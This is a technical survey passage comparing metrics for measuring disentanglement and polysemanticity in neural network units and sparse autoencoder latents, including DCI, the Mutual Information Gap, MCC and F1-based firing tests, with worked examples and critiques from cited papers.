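Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to using entropy. In their example with 11 features, each unit has a share of 0.8 for its main feature and 0.02 for each of the other ten. They consider this unit disentangled, but it scores only 0.6. Its effective number of features is 2.6 by e^H but 1.25 by P, the measure that Plettscher uses. So the objection applies only if many weak ties should count for little.

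A more serious problem for measuring polysemanticity is that the predictors work from units to features, while a neuron's response goes from features to units. Suppose unit 1 computes f1 and unit 2 computes f1 + f2. A perfect linear predictor recovers the features as

- f1 = unit 1
- f2 = unit 2 − unit 1

Unit 1 is equally important for recovering both features, so its disentanglement is 0. Unit 2 is important only for recovering f2, so its disentanglement is 1. Yet unit 1 responds to only one feature, while unit 2 responds to both. DCI disentanglement measures how many features a unit helps to recover, which can differ from how many it responds to.

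### The Mutual Information Gap

The Mutual Information Gap avoids predictors. The mutual information between a unit z and a feature f is

I(z; f) = H(f) − H(f | z)

where H(f) is the uncertainty about the feature and H(f | z) is the uncertainty that remains once the unit's activation is known. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the gap, which takes three steps:

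1. Compute the mutual information between every unit and every feature.
2. For each feature, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by H(f).
3. Average the results over the features.

Suppose each feature in the example network is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so H(f) is one bit. The table gives the mutual information in bits.

| | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
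| Neuron A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The average gap is 1/3. Neuron A lowers it because mixing f1 and f2 loses information: an activation of 1 could come from either.

A unit can mix features without this penalty if it loses no information about them. For example, f1 + 2·f2 has a different value for each combination of two binary features. If no other unit carries information about them, both features have a gap of 1, although the unit's DCI disentanglement is 0 when these are the only two features. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) notes that one unit holding every feature would get a perfect gap score. In *FAVAE* (2019), strong regularization during training gathered all the features in one unit and raised the gap, and the paper excluded such cases from its experiments. Estermann,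 Marks and Yanik (2020) reported DCI disentanglement alongside the gap in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* to address this weakness.

The gap also penalizes pure units that share a feature. Carbonneau and colleagues copied each of four features into two units. With a random forest, DCI disentanglement was 1.0 and completeness was 0.7, but the gap was 0.0. With two features copied into four units each, completeness fell to 0.4 while the gap stayed at 0.0, because the gap depends only on the top two units for each feature.

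Spreading a feature over several units can be desirable. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, while its sine and cosine change smoothly. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore consider it more important in practice for each unit to encode only one feature than for each feature to be encoded by only one unit. The sine and cosine representation also had a gap of 0.0.

Two later scores address the missing penalty for mixing. MIG-sup reverses the direction by taking the gap between the two features that each unit carries most information about. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed a score now known as JEMMIG:

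H(f, z₁) − I(z₁; f) + I(z₂; f)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two most informative units for feature f, and lower scores are better. The added term H(f, z₁), the joint uncertainty about the feature and its best unit, grows when the unit carries information about anything else. For a unit that copies f1, the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 bits. For the unit f1 + 2·f2, it is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 bit.

#### Rare features

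Mutual information also depends on how often features occur. When each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neuron B carries as much information about f2, which inhibits it, as about f3. If each feature is present only 5 percent of the time, f2 rarely switches B off, so B carries 0.26 bits about f3 and 0.004 bits about f2. Applying DCI's entropy formula to the mutual information matrix gives B a disentanglement of 0.37 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, although the weights are the same.

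### BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores

Both scores test whether the feature the experimenter held constant can be identified from the units. They are named after two kinds of variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose training also pushes its codes toward a simple probability distribution.

To compute the BetaVAE score, the experimenter chooses a feature and draws pairs of examples that share its value while the other features vary. The experimenter then averages the absolute difference in each unit's activation over the pairs. A linear classifier predicts which feature was chosen from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

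This classifier can succeed even if every unit is mixed. The average differences for A and B in the example network are as follows when zeros and ones are equally likely.

| Shared feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| f2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| f3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A linear classifier can separate these three patterns, so the score approaches 1 as the number of pairs grows. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same problem when they gradually mixed each feature with its neighbor. The BetaVAE score was still perfect when every unit was an equal mixture of two features.

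The FactorVAE score uses many batches of examples, where all the examples in a batch share one feature's value. Each unit is rescaled by its standard deviation over the full dataset, and the unit that varies least is recorded for each batch. A majority vote over the batches assigns each recorded unit to one feature. The score is the fraction of batches in which the recorded unit's assigned feature matches the shared one.

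Mixed units can pass this test too, as long as each feature has its largest share in a different unit. Sepliarskaia and colleagues built three units, each a weighted sum of all three features with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the FactorVAE score was 1.

### Agreement among trained models

Locatello and colleagues compared the scores in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They trained 1,800 variational autoencoders per data set, using six training methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. For each pair of scores, they computed the rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two scores order the models.

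Five of the six scores in the comparison correlated strongly with one another on three of the seven data sets and mildly on the other four. The exception was Modularity, which compares the mutual information a unit shares with its main feature to the mutual information it shares with the other features. BetaVAE agreed particularly well with FactorVAE, as did the Mutual Information Gap with DCI disentanglement.

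The agreement in the first pair is unsurprising, since both scores are computed by holding a feature constant and finding units that change less. The agreement in the second is odd because the gap measures whether each feature is captured by one unit, while DCI disentanglement measures whether each unit captures one feature. The longer study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, investigated this by applying different summaries to the same matrix. The gap then agreed consistently with DCI completeness and less with DCI disentanglement, as their definitions suggest.

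The two kinds of score agree across models partly because of which models training produced. Both are high when units and features match one to one, and both are low when all the features are mixed across all the units. They differ most when one feature spreads over several pure units or one unit holds several whole features. The trained models tended to have one-to-one or many-to-many relations rather than single features spread over several units, so the correlation does not justify using the gap as a measure of polysemanticity in other networks.

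Individual models can also contradict the overall correlation. Two models trained on the same images of simple shapes looked about equally good at separating the features. The first had the higher gap (0.66 versus 0.33), but the second had the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77).

Carbonneau and colleagues simulated choosing among 36 configurations of one type of autoencoder on two image sets. Many pairs of scores agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly opposite orders.

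### Codes with a known structure

Nobody knows in advance which score is right for a trained model. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, avoided this problem by defining the codes directly. Their three features each took 11 values from 0 to 1. Parentheses in the table group the units intended for one feature.

| Construction | Code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | Gap | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
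|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The three features after a random rotation | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Entanglement | A rotation and an exponential, both applied twice | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Duplicate | (f1, f2, f3), (f1, f2, f3), f3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Complement | (f2, f3), (f1, f3), (f1, f2) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Misalignment | f2, f3, f1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
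| Redundancy | (f1, −f1), f2, f3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Contraction | Each feature times 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear | f1², f2², f3² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | Always 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random values | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores disagree sharply on the rotated code. All its units mix features, but it scores 0.96 on BetaVAE because holding a feature constant still leaves a recognizable pattern across the units. The gap of 0.17 and the DCI disentanglement of 0.40 reflect the mixing. The predictors' direction doesn't matter here, because undoing a rotation uses the same weights as the rotation itself.

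Carbonneau and colleagues consider it a flaw that such scores penalize rotation, since the features remain independent and recoverable. This objection is fair for a layer without special axes, but a measure of polysemanticity should detect rotation when neurons have their own activation functions.

Zhang and Sugiyama count the duplicate, complement and misaligned codes as failures because each block should contain only its own feature. But every unit in these codes is pure, so a DCI disentanglement of 1.00 is correct when units are judged one at a time.

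Some of the other values do not follow from the standard definitions. Every feature in the duplicate and complement codes has at least two identical units, so the gap should be 0, as it was for the copied features of Carbonneau and colleagues. The redundant code should have a gap of 2/3. The reported 1.00 is the result of taking the gap for each unit across features, as in MIG-sup. The misaligned code should also have a FactorVAE score of 1, because the majority vote does not depend on the order of the units. The reported zeros are consistent with a version that requires each unit to match the feature with the same index. The 0.34 for the rotated code may be too low for the same reason.

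### Features that vary together

All these scores assume that the features vary independently. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, where color and type are different ideas but a banana is usually yellow. A unit that responds only to type therefore also carries information about color.

The effect can be large. Suppose two binary features are equally often 0 and 1 and agree in 90 percent of examples, and each of two units copies a different feature. Each unit carries 1 bit about its own feature and 0.53 bits about the other, so the gap is 0.47, and DCI's entropy formula applied to the mutual information gives a disentanglement of only 0.07. A good predictor would ignore the wrong unit and give both units a score of 1. The predictor therefore works better for correlated features, but mutual information correctly identifies the pure unit in the earlier example with f1 and f1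 + f2. *A Sober Look* recommends computing DCI from both matrices if possible, which would reveal either error as a disagreement between the two scores.

Scores that rely on predictors can be too low when one feature completely determines another. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, gave every feature its own unit but made one feature a function of another. DCI disentanglement dropped because the predictors could use either unit for the same information. Plettscher's inclusive feature lists can cause the same error because they contain both a circle and the pixels that compose it.

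Averaged scores can also hide mixing caused by correlation between features. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on data in which one pair of features was correlated. The models mixed this pair much more than other pairs, but the common scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, partly because they average over all features. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore recommend a separate score for each feature. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports the gap separately for each feature.

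### The quality of the predictor

DCI also needs a predictor that can find the relation between units and features. Lasso can fail even when the relation is simple. In the experiment with copied features, it used only one copy, so completeness was 1.0 instead of 0.7. When Carbonneau and colleagues replaced the code with pure noise, lasso still gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3, because it found a few accidental relations. Informativeness would reveal this problem, so the other two scores should be reported with it.

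A linear predictor also misses nonlinear relations. The SAP score is similar to the Mutual Information Gap, but it can use the accuracy of a linear regression from each unit instead of mutual information. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tested it on two units that computed f1¹⁵ and f2¹⁵. The score was 0.32, even though each unit determines one feature exactly.

Carbonneau and colleagues prefer DCI with a random forest to the other scores they tested, but it requires careful tuning. If the forest fits noise, units look more mixed than they are. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis, also found that choices about the predictor strongly affected the DCI scores. It switched to linear regression and measured each unit's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the prediction worsened.

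Mutual information needs no predictor, but estimating it usually requires dividing activations into bins. The binning explains how squaring the features could lower the gap to 0.88 in the constructed codes, even though each unit still determined its feature exactly.

### More features than units

The ideal in DCI is a one-to-one match between units and features. *DCI-ES* (2022), which extends the framework, allows extra units to be "dead", meaning they predict nothing. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units, so no one-to-one match is possible and the layer cannot reach the ideal however well it works.

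The limit is easiest to see in the FactorVAE score, which assigns each unit to one feature. With m units and n > m equally frequent features, the score can be at most m/n. The example network can therefore score at most 2/3, and a network with 64 units and 512 features at most 1/8.

DCI disentanglement has a higher limit, which makes it easier to misread. If 512 features are divided evenly among 64 units, so that each unit has eight to itself, the score is 1 − ln 8 / ln 512 = 2/3. No arrangement scores higher if all features have the same total importance, because knowing the unit reduces the uncertainty about the feature by at most ln 64. Units that mix eight features each can therefore score 0.67, which may look fairly good.

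Superposition also makes the predictors' importances misleading. In the example network without its ReLUs, with independent features of equal variance, the best linear estimates are

- f1 ≈ (2A + B)/3
- f2 ≈ (A − B)/3
- f3 ≈ (A + 2B)/3

Neuron B does not respond to f1, but it helps to estimate f1 because adding it cancels some of the f2 in neuron A. Every neuron is therefore important for every feature. The disentanglement of both neurons drops to 0.05, from 0.37 with the absolute weights, although their responses have not changed. The estimates recover only two thirds of each feature's variance, so even the best linear predictor is not a good one here.

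The Mutual Information Gap has the opposite problem. It can be 1, its maximum, even with fewer units than features, because a unit that can take many different values can encode several features without loss.

One could instead apply these scores to a sparse autoencoder, which usually has enough latents to give each feature its own. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies DCI-ES to interpretability methods on data with known concepts. But a large number of units can inflate DCI disentanglement. Joshi and colleagues constructed codes in which every unit was a linear mixture of the features. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as features to about 0.80 with ten times as many, probably because some of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to a single feature and the predictors rely on those. Comparing the score with that of an equal number of random mixtures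 would reveal the inflation.

Joshi and colleagues looked at 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering the true features. The most common metric was a correlation-based matching score, which pairs each feature with a single unit. Two papers used DCI, and none used the gap.

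## Matching learned directions to the true ones

The matching score that Joshi and colleagues found most often in their review compares activations. Researchers studying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use a version that compares directions instead. In the usual synthetic test, each activation vector is a sum of known feature directions, so researchers can check whether the SAE has learned those directions.

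The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The neuron-by-feature matrix contains the cosine between each learned direction and each true direction, with one row per latent.

### Three summaries of the same cosines

Let c_ji be the cosine between the direction of latent j and that of feature i. The simplest summary is the nearest-match cosine of a feature, the largest entry in its column:

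max_j c_ji

A feature's maximum cosine similarity with the latents is close to 1 if at least one latent points in the feature's direction. The same latent can be the nearest match for several features.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules this out by pairing each feature with a different latent. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total. For L latents and N features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compute

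MCC = (1/min(L, N)) · Σ |c_ji|, summed over the matched pairs.

Mencattini and colleagues look along the rows instead. Their polysemanticity score for m latents is

P = (1/m) · Σ_j (1 − max_i c_ji²)

It is 0 if every latent lies exactly along one feature's direction, and it rises as latents become mixtures.

In the example network, we can treat each neuron's row of weights as a learned direction. Each feature has its own input coordinate, so the true directions are the coordinate axes.

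| | f1 | f2 | f3 | 1 − largest squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron B | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Nearest match | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | |

The polysemanticity score is 0.5. One of the best pairings matches A with f1 and B with f3, which gives an MCC of 0.71. Feature f2 has no partner, but this doesn't lower the MCC because the formula divides by two, the smaller of the two counts. Dividing by three would give 0.47.

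The MCC is a fairly high 0.71 even though both neurons are even mixtures of two features. If features are at right angles, an even mixture of k of them has a cosine of 1/√k with each, so a layer of such mixtures can have an MCC of 0.5 with four features per latent and 0.32 with ten.

Squaring the cosine makes the mixing easier to see, because the result, 1/k, is each feature's share of the mixture. For a single latent with polysemanticity P, 1/(1 − P) is then an effective number of features, with squared weights as the shares. Squaring also reduces the contribution of features with small weights. The earlier neuron with one response of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 had an effective number of 2 by Plettscher's count, but only 1.01 here if those numbers are its weights.

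All three scores detect the rotation that capacity missed. The pair of neurons rotated by 45 degrees has an MCC of 0.71 and a polysemanticity score of 0.5.

The scores treat the sign of the cosine differently. A latent pointing exactly away from a feature has a cosine of −1, which the MCC and the polysemanticity score count as perfect alignment. Latent activations are usually zero or positive, so such a latent can only subtract the feature from the reconstruction. The nearest-match cosine keeps the sign, so it does not count this latent as aligned.

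Mencattini and colleagues point out that a perfectly monosemantic SAE can still get a low MCC if many latents share one feature. The table shows an example with four latents and four orthogonal features.

| Learned directions | Average nearest match | MCC | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two latents for f1, two for f2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four different even mixtures of all features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
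| All four latents for f1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second and third dictionaries have the same MCC, although all the latents are pure in one and mixed in the other. Only the polysemanticity score distinguishes them. But a dictionary with four copies of f1 also gets a perfect polysemanticity score despite missing three features, so the score should be used with a measure of coverage, such as the nearest-match cosine.

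### Two scores called MCC

The name "mean correlation coefficient" is older than its use for directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. That version computes the correlation between each unit's activation and each feature's coefficient over many examples, instead of the cosine between their directions, and then finds the best one-to-one matching in the same way. Some researchers use rank correlations, which also give the maximum score to a unit whose activation is a nonlinear but increasing function of one feature.

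The two versions can differ even for the example network. Suppose the features are independent and each is either 0 or 1.

| | Each feature present half the time | Each feature present 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A with f1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of B with f3 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| MCC from activations | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MCC from directions | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As with mutual information, B looks purer when features are rare. The weights have not changed, and neither has the direction version.

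For an SAE, the two versions also test different parts. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. SAE researchers usually take the cosines from the decoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this difference to locate the source of a failure. If the directions match but the activations do not, the SAE has learned the right dictionary, but its encoder activates the wrong latents. If the directions are wrong, improving the encoder would help little.

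They found both failures in synthetic data. In one setting, 100 features shared 47 dimensions, with ten present at a time. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest latent activations in each example, learned directions with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true ones. Yet their activation MCC leveled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, even with much more training data. When they kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with an optimization that searches for the best sparse code for each example, the activation MCC was about 0.87.

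With 5,000 features, the average cosine fell to between 0.2 and 0.35, and replacing the encoder no longer helped. The same optimization with the true directions scored at least 0.95 on data like the training data, so the task was solvable and the learned directions were the main obstacle.

Conversely, a latent's activations can match a true feature perfectly while its decoder direction does not. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 exactly when f1 is present, and f2, which has no latent of its own, is present in 80 percent of those cases. With no biases, and ignoring other features, the decoder direction with the lowest squared error is the average activation vector when f1 is present. This is v1 + 0.8·v2, where the true directions v1 and v2 are assumed to be orthogonal unit vectors. The latent's activations correlate perfectly with f1, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.78 with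 v1. Someone who wants to know what the latent's firing indicates can call it pure, but using its direction to add f1 to a network's activations will also add f2.

### Correlation, missing features and noise

The activation version has a serious weakness when features occur together. Suppose f1 and f2 both have variance 1 and their correlation is r. A unit that computes f1 + f2 has covariance 1 + r with f1 and variance 2 + 2r, so its correlation with f1 is

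(1 + r)/√(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r)/2)

| Correlation between the features | −0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of f1 + f2 with f1 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The unit is the same even mixture in every column. At r = 0.8, its score would normally pass for nearly perfect recovery.

Joshi and colleagues also consider a unit that computes an uneven mixture, f1 + ε·f2, with ε between 0 and 1. If r is the correlation between the two features, they show that the unit's correlation with f1 is lowest at r = −ε and approaches 1 as r approaches 1 or −1. When the features are nearly copies or nearly opposites, almost any mixture of them correlates strongly, positively or negatively, with both.

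The high score is partly justified, because the sum of two features that nearly always occur together predicts each of them well. That may be enough for someone who only wants predictions on similar data. But the score is no evidence that the unit responds to only one feature, and a unit that responds to both will wrongly indicate one when only the other occurs.

Comparing directions avoids this problem because directions do not depend on which features occur together. But overlap between the true directions has the same effect. If two feature directions have cosine c, an even mixture of the two has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each.

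Joshi and colleagues make a more general argument, of which correlation is one case. Every metric carries assumptions about how the features vary and about how the units relate to them. If a test violates those assumptions, the metric can give a wrong score however many examples one collects. They therefore propose four requirements:

- The score should depend on the units and not on correlations between the features.
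- It should fall when the units lose an independent feature, but not when they omit one that the others determine.
- Adding units should not change the score if the same features remain recoverable in the same form.
- Units that contain no information should score close to 0.

One evaluation of the metrics constructed the units' activations directly from known features, without training any networks. MCC violated all four requirements. When the features were highly correlated, it reached 0.97 for units that mixed features. A code that kept one feature out of ten and dropped the rest scored 1, because MCC averages only over matched pairs. When several units represented each feature jointly, as sine and cosine do for an angle, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per feature to about 0.65 with ten, although the features were still fully recoverable.

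For correlated features, Joshi and colleagues recommend R², the share of each feature's variance that a regression on all the units can explain. But R² is 1 for any invertible linear mixture of the features, so it measures whether the information is present and cannot detect polysemanticity.

The last requirement is to account for chance, because the matching picks out the largest correlations even when the units are pure noise. With m noise units and n examples, each sample correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound of √(2 ln m / n) for the expected MCC when there are many more units than features. In one of their experiments with half as many units as examples, noise scored 0.83.

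They conclude that MCC is unreliable if m/n is above about 0.1. Their formula does not support a fixed cutoff for m/n, because its bound depends on m only through log m. At m/n = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 for 10 units and 100 examples, but only 0.02 for 4,096 units and 40,960 examples. They also recommend computing the same metric on random units with the same numbers of units, features and examples, which is safer.

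The direction version also needs such a baseline, which depends on the number of dimensions rather than the number of examples. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so an average nearest match of 0.35 in that setting is no evidence of learning.

### Reconstruction without recovery

These numbers come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an SAE that reconstructs its input well has found the true features. The test had 32 features per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic tests typically had about two. The higher ratio is closer to that of SAEs for language models.

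The researchers drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each example contained about 20 independent features with varying strengths, and its activation vector was the sum of their directions weighted by strength. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. For each true feature, the researchers computed the nearest-match cosine, a metric from a 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues.

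In the first setting, all features were equally frequent. Three of the four SAE designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activation vectors but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a nearest-match cosine above 0.8. A latent that mixes two features at right angles with weights of 4 and 3 has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with the more heavily weighted feature, so this threshold is not especially strict. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

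In the second setting, some features were present in 6 percent of examples and others in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Across both settings, those three designs explained between 67 and 73 percent of the variance.

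A rough calculation shows how little such figures prove. Take 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the features, and for each activation vector add up the 20 that point closest to it. In 100 dimensions, those 20 have an average cosine of about 0.28 with the vector. The squared cosine between their sum and the vector is then about

(20 · 0.28)² / ((20 · 0.28)² + 20 · (1 − 0.28²)) ≈ 0.63

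With the right scaling, the sum explains 63 percent of the variance without any learned directions. With so many latents to choose from, some combination will always fit fairly well.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of latents active for each example. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some examples can use more latents than others, which makes it easier for training to settle on other solutions. They doubt that the advantage carries over to real language models. Even so, the near-perfect result shows that an SAE of this size could find the features and that the nearest-match cosine could detect this success, which helps in interpreting the failures.

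### When merging features pays

Korznikov and colleagues used independent features. Mencattini and colleagues ask what an SAE should do when features occur together, and find that merging them can be the best solution.

They describe an SAE by three quantities. The rate R is the average number of active latents, the distortion D is the average squared reconstruction error, and P is the polysemanticity score. The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate that an SAE can achieve within given limits on the other two:

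R*(D₀, P₀) = min R, subject to D ≤ D₀ and P ≤ P₀

(Strictly, it is an infimum, since there may be no SAE that reaches the lowest value.) Their first theorem states that, for any data and any class of SAEs, tightening the limit on P can never lower the required rate or the achievable distortion at a given rate. This is weaker than it sounds, because a stricter limit only removes candidate SAEs, and the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower. The same proof would work for any other number assigned to an SAE, and the theorem allows for the possibility that a stricter limit changes neither rate nor distortion. Mencattini and colleagues also use it to audit metrics for real language models.

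To calculate the price, they assume that the feature directions are at right angles and have length 1, that features are either present or absent, and that every latent direction is a plain sum of one or more feature directions. A pure latent that fires correctly then removes exactly one unit of squared error. For every pure SAE whose latents fire only when their features are present, at most one per feature, it follows that

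D + R = average number of features present

If examples contain three features on average, a pure SAE with an average error of 1 needs two active latents on average. A latent that represents two features can remove two units of error, so an SAE with merged latents may reach the same error with fewer active latents. The second theorem states this as a "rate tax": if no pure SAE can match the best mixed one at rate k, any pure SAE that reconstructs at least as well must have a rate above k. This condition already assumes most of the conclusion, and the equation adds how far above k the rate must be.

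#### Three features and two latents

The argument is clearest in an example with three features, i, j and k, and only two latents, which also assumes that the SAE has no biases. The error for an input is the number of features that the reconstruction omits or wrongly adds. Let p_ij be the probability that exactly i and j are present, and likewise for other combinations.

The baseline is a pure SAE with one latent for j and one for k, which misses i whenever i is present. The table shows when four alternatives have a lower error than this baseline, assuming both latents can be active at once.

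| Alternative pair of latents | Lower error if |
|---|---|
| i and j together; k | p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk |
| j and k together; i | p_i + p_ijk > p_j + p_k |
| i and j together; i without j | p_i + p_ij > p_j + p_k + 2p_jk |
| i and j together; j without i | p_ij > p_k + p_ik + p_jk |

In the first line, the merged latent makes an error of 1 whenever exactly one of i and j is present, while the pure SAE makes an error of 1 whenever i is present. Both make this error when i occurs without j, so those cases cancel. Merging is therefore better if i and j occur together more often than j occurs without i, which means i is present in more than half of the examples that contain j.

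If only one latent may be active at a time, the first condition relaxes to p_ij + p_ijk > p_j, so stricter sparsity makes merging favorable in more cases. Merging can be favorable even when both latents may be active, because there are only two latents for three features.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that merging depends on how often features occur together, and that correlation is at best a proxy for this. Their condition allows merging even when features are uncorrelated. If all three features are independent and each is present 60 percent of the time, the pure SAE has an average error of 0.6 and the merged one 0.48. For rare features, however, frequent co-occurrence and high correlation are nearly equivalent. If i and j are each present in 1 percent of examples, i can be present in more than half of the examples containing j only if their correlation is above about 0.49.

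The distinction also depends on the SAE having no biases. Suppose one latent must represent two features, each present with probability p and both together with probability q, and its activation can take any positive value. A latent along v_i + v_j then has an average error of p − q. Without a bias, a pure latent for j has an error of p, so merging is better if the features ever occur together. A bias lets the SAE always output the average amount of i, which reduces the pure latent's error to p − p². Merging is then better only if q > p², which means the features are positively correlated. SAEs for language models normally have biases.

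Mencattini and colleagues found the same general tendency. In a small SAE with three latents for four features, the directions were nearly pure at the start of training and rotated into mixtures as the error fell. They also trained TopK SAEs with a penalty on mixing, using 20 features in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be at right angles. Purer SAEs had higher error at the same rate, or a higher rate at the same error.

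They infer that reducing polysemanticity without losing sparsity or accuracy requires different training data, "not the architecture or the optimizer". This would follow if trained SAEs were already the best possible ones, but Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that they often are not. When features were independent and equally frequent, any given feature accompanied another in only 0.6 percent of cases, and there was a latent available for each. The three-feature argument gives no reason to merge features under those conditions, yet three designs missed nearly every feature. TopK found them in the same data, so the architecture did make a difference.

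### What alignment leaves out

All these direction scores assume that each feature has one fixed direction. An angle represented by its sine and cosine occupies a plane instead, so two latents that divide that plane cleanly have no true direction to match. Deep layers can cause the same problem for these scores as for capacity.

The scores also require a complete list of features. Adding "f1 and f2 together" to the example network's list, with a direction halfway between those of f1 and f2, would give neuron A an exact match and lower its polysemanticity from 0.5 to 0. MCC also depends on the numbers of latents and features. An SAE with a quarter as many latents as features can score 1 while missing three quarters of the features. With twice as many latents as features, MCC can be 1 even if half of the latents are arbitrary mixtures, as long as the other half match. Korznikov and colleagues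 could give their SAEs exactly one latent per feature, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

Finally, a neuron whose weights match one feature's direction can still respond to other features. In the earlier example of compressed inputs, the neuron that copies x1 = f1 + f3 has weights (1, 0), which is exactly the direction of f1. Its polysemanticity score is therefore 0, although it fires just as strongly for f3. Its cosine with f3 is 0.71, but the score uses only the largest cosine in the row.

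This matters less for a decoder direction, because the decoder only determines what a latent writes. Whether the latent fires at the right times depends on the encoder, so Mencattini and colleagues also define a joint score that adds the polysemanticity of the encoder's directions to that of the decoder's. The joint score cannot replace a test on actual examples, since biases and competition between latents also affect firing. A latent can point exactly at a true feature and never fire, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count such latents separately.

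## Firing and ablation tests

Researchers compare when a latent fires with when the true feature is present. This catches latents that point in the direction of a feature but never fire for it. In a stricter test, they remove the latent and check whether the network loses that feature and nothing else.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a unit fires when its activation is above zero, and each feature is either present or absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each unit to the true feature whose direction has the largest absolute cosine similarity with the unit's direction. They then calculate the pair's precision (the share of the unit's firings in which the feature is present), recall (the share of the feature's occurrences in which the unit fires) and F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

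The scores for a whole autoencoder are averages over its latents. This version of precision counts every firing, however weak, unlike precision over a neuron's top images.

In the example network, let each feature be 0 or 1, independently of the others. The table compares neuron A with f1 and neuron B with f3.

| How often features occur | Pair | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three 10% | A and f1 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 |
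| All three 10% | B and f3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| f2 0.1%, the others 10% | A and f1 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.996 |
| f2 0.1%, the others 10% | B and f3 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

Neuron A loses precision because it also fires for f2, and neuron B loses recall because f2 can switch it off. The activation ratio did not show this suppression, but F1 does because the test data contain examples with f2 and f3 together.

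When f2 is rare, A looks like a nearly perfect detector of f1, even though its weights are the same and it still fires every time f2 occurs. The F1 score therefore measures how reliably A's firing indicates f1 on similar data, not how many features A responds to. In a synthetic task, one can separate the two by measuring how often A fires when f2 is present and f1 is absent, which is 100 percent of the time however rare f2 is.

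The F1 score of a useless unit also depends on the feature's frequency, p. A unit that always fires has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This F1 is 0.18 for a feature present 10 percent of the time and 0.67 for one present half the time.

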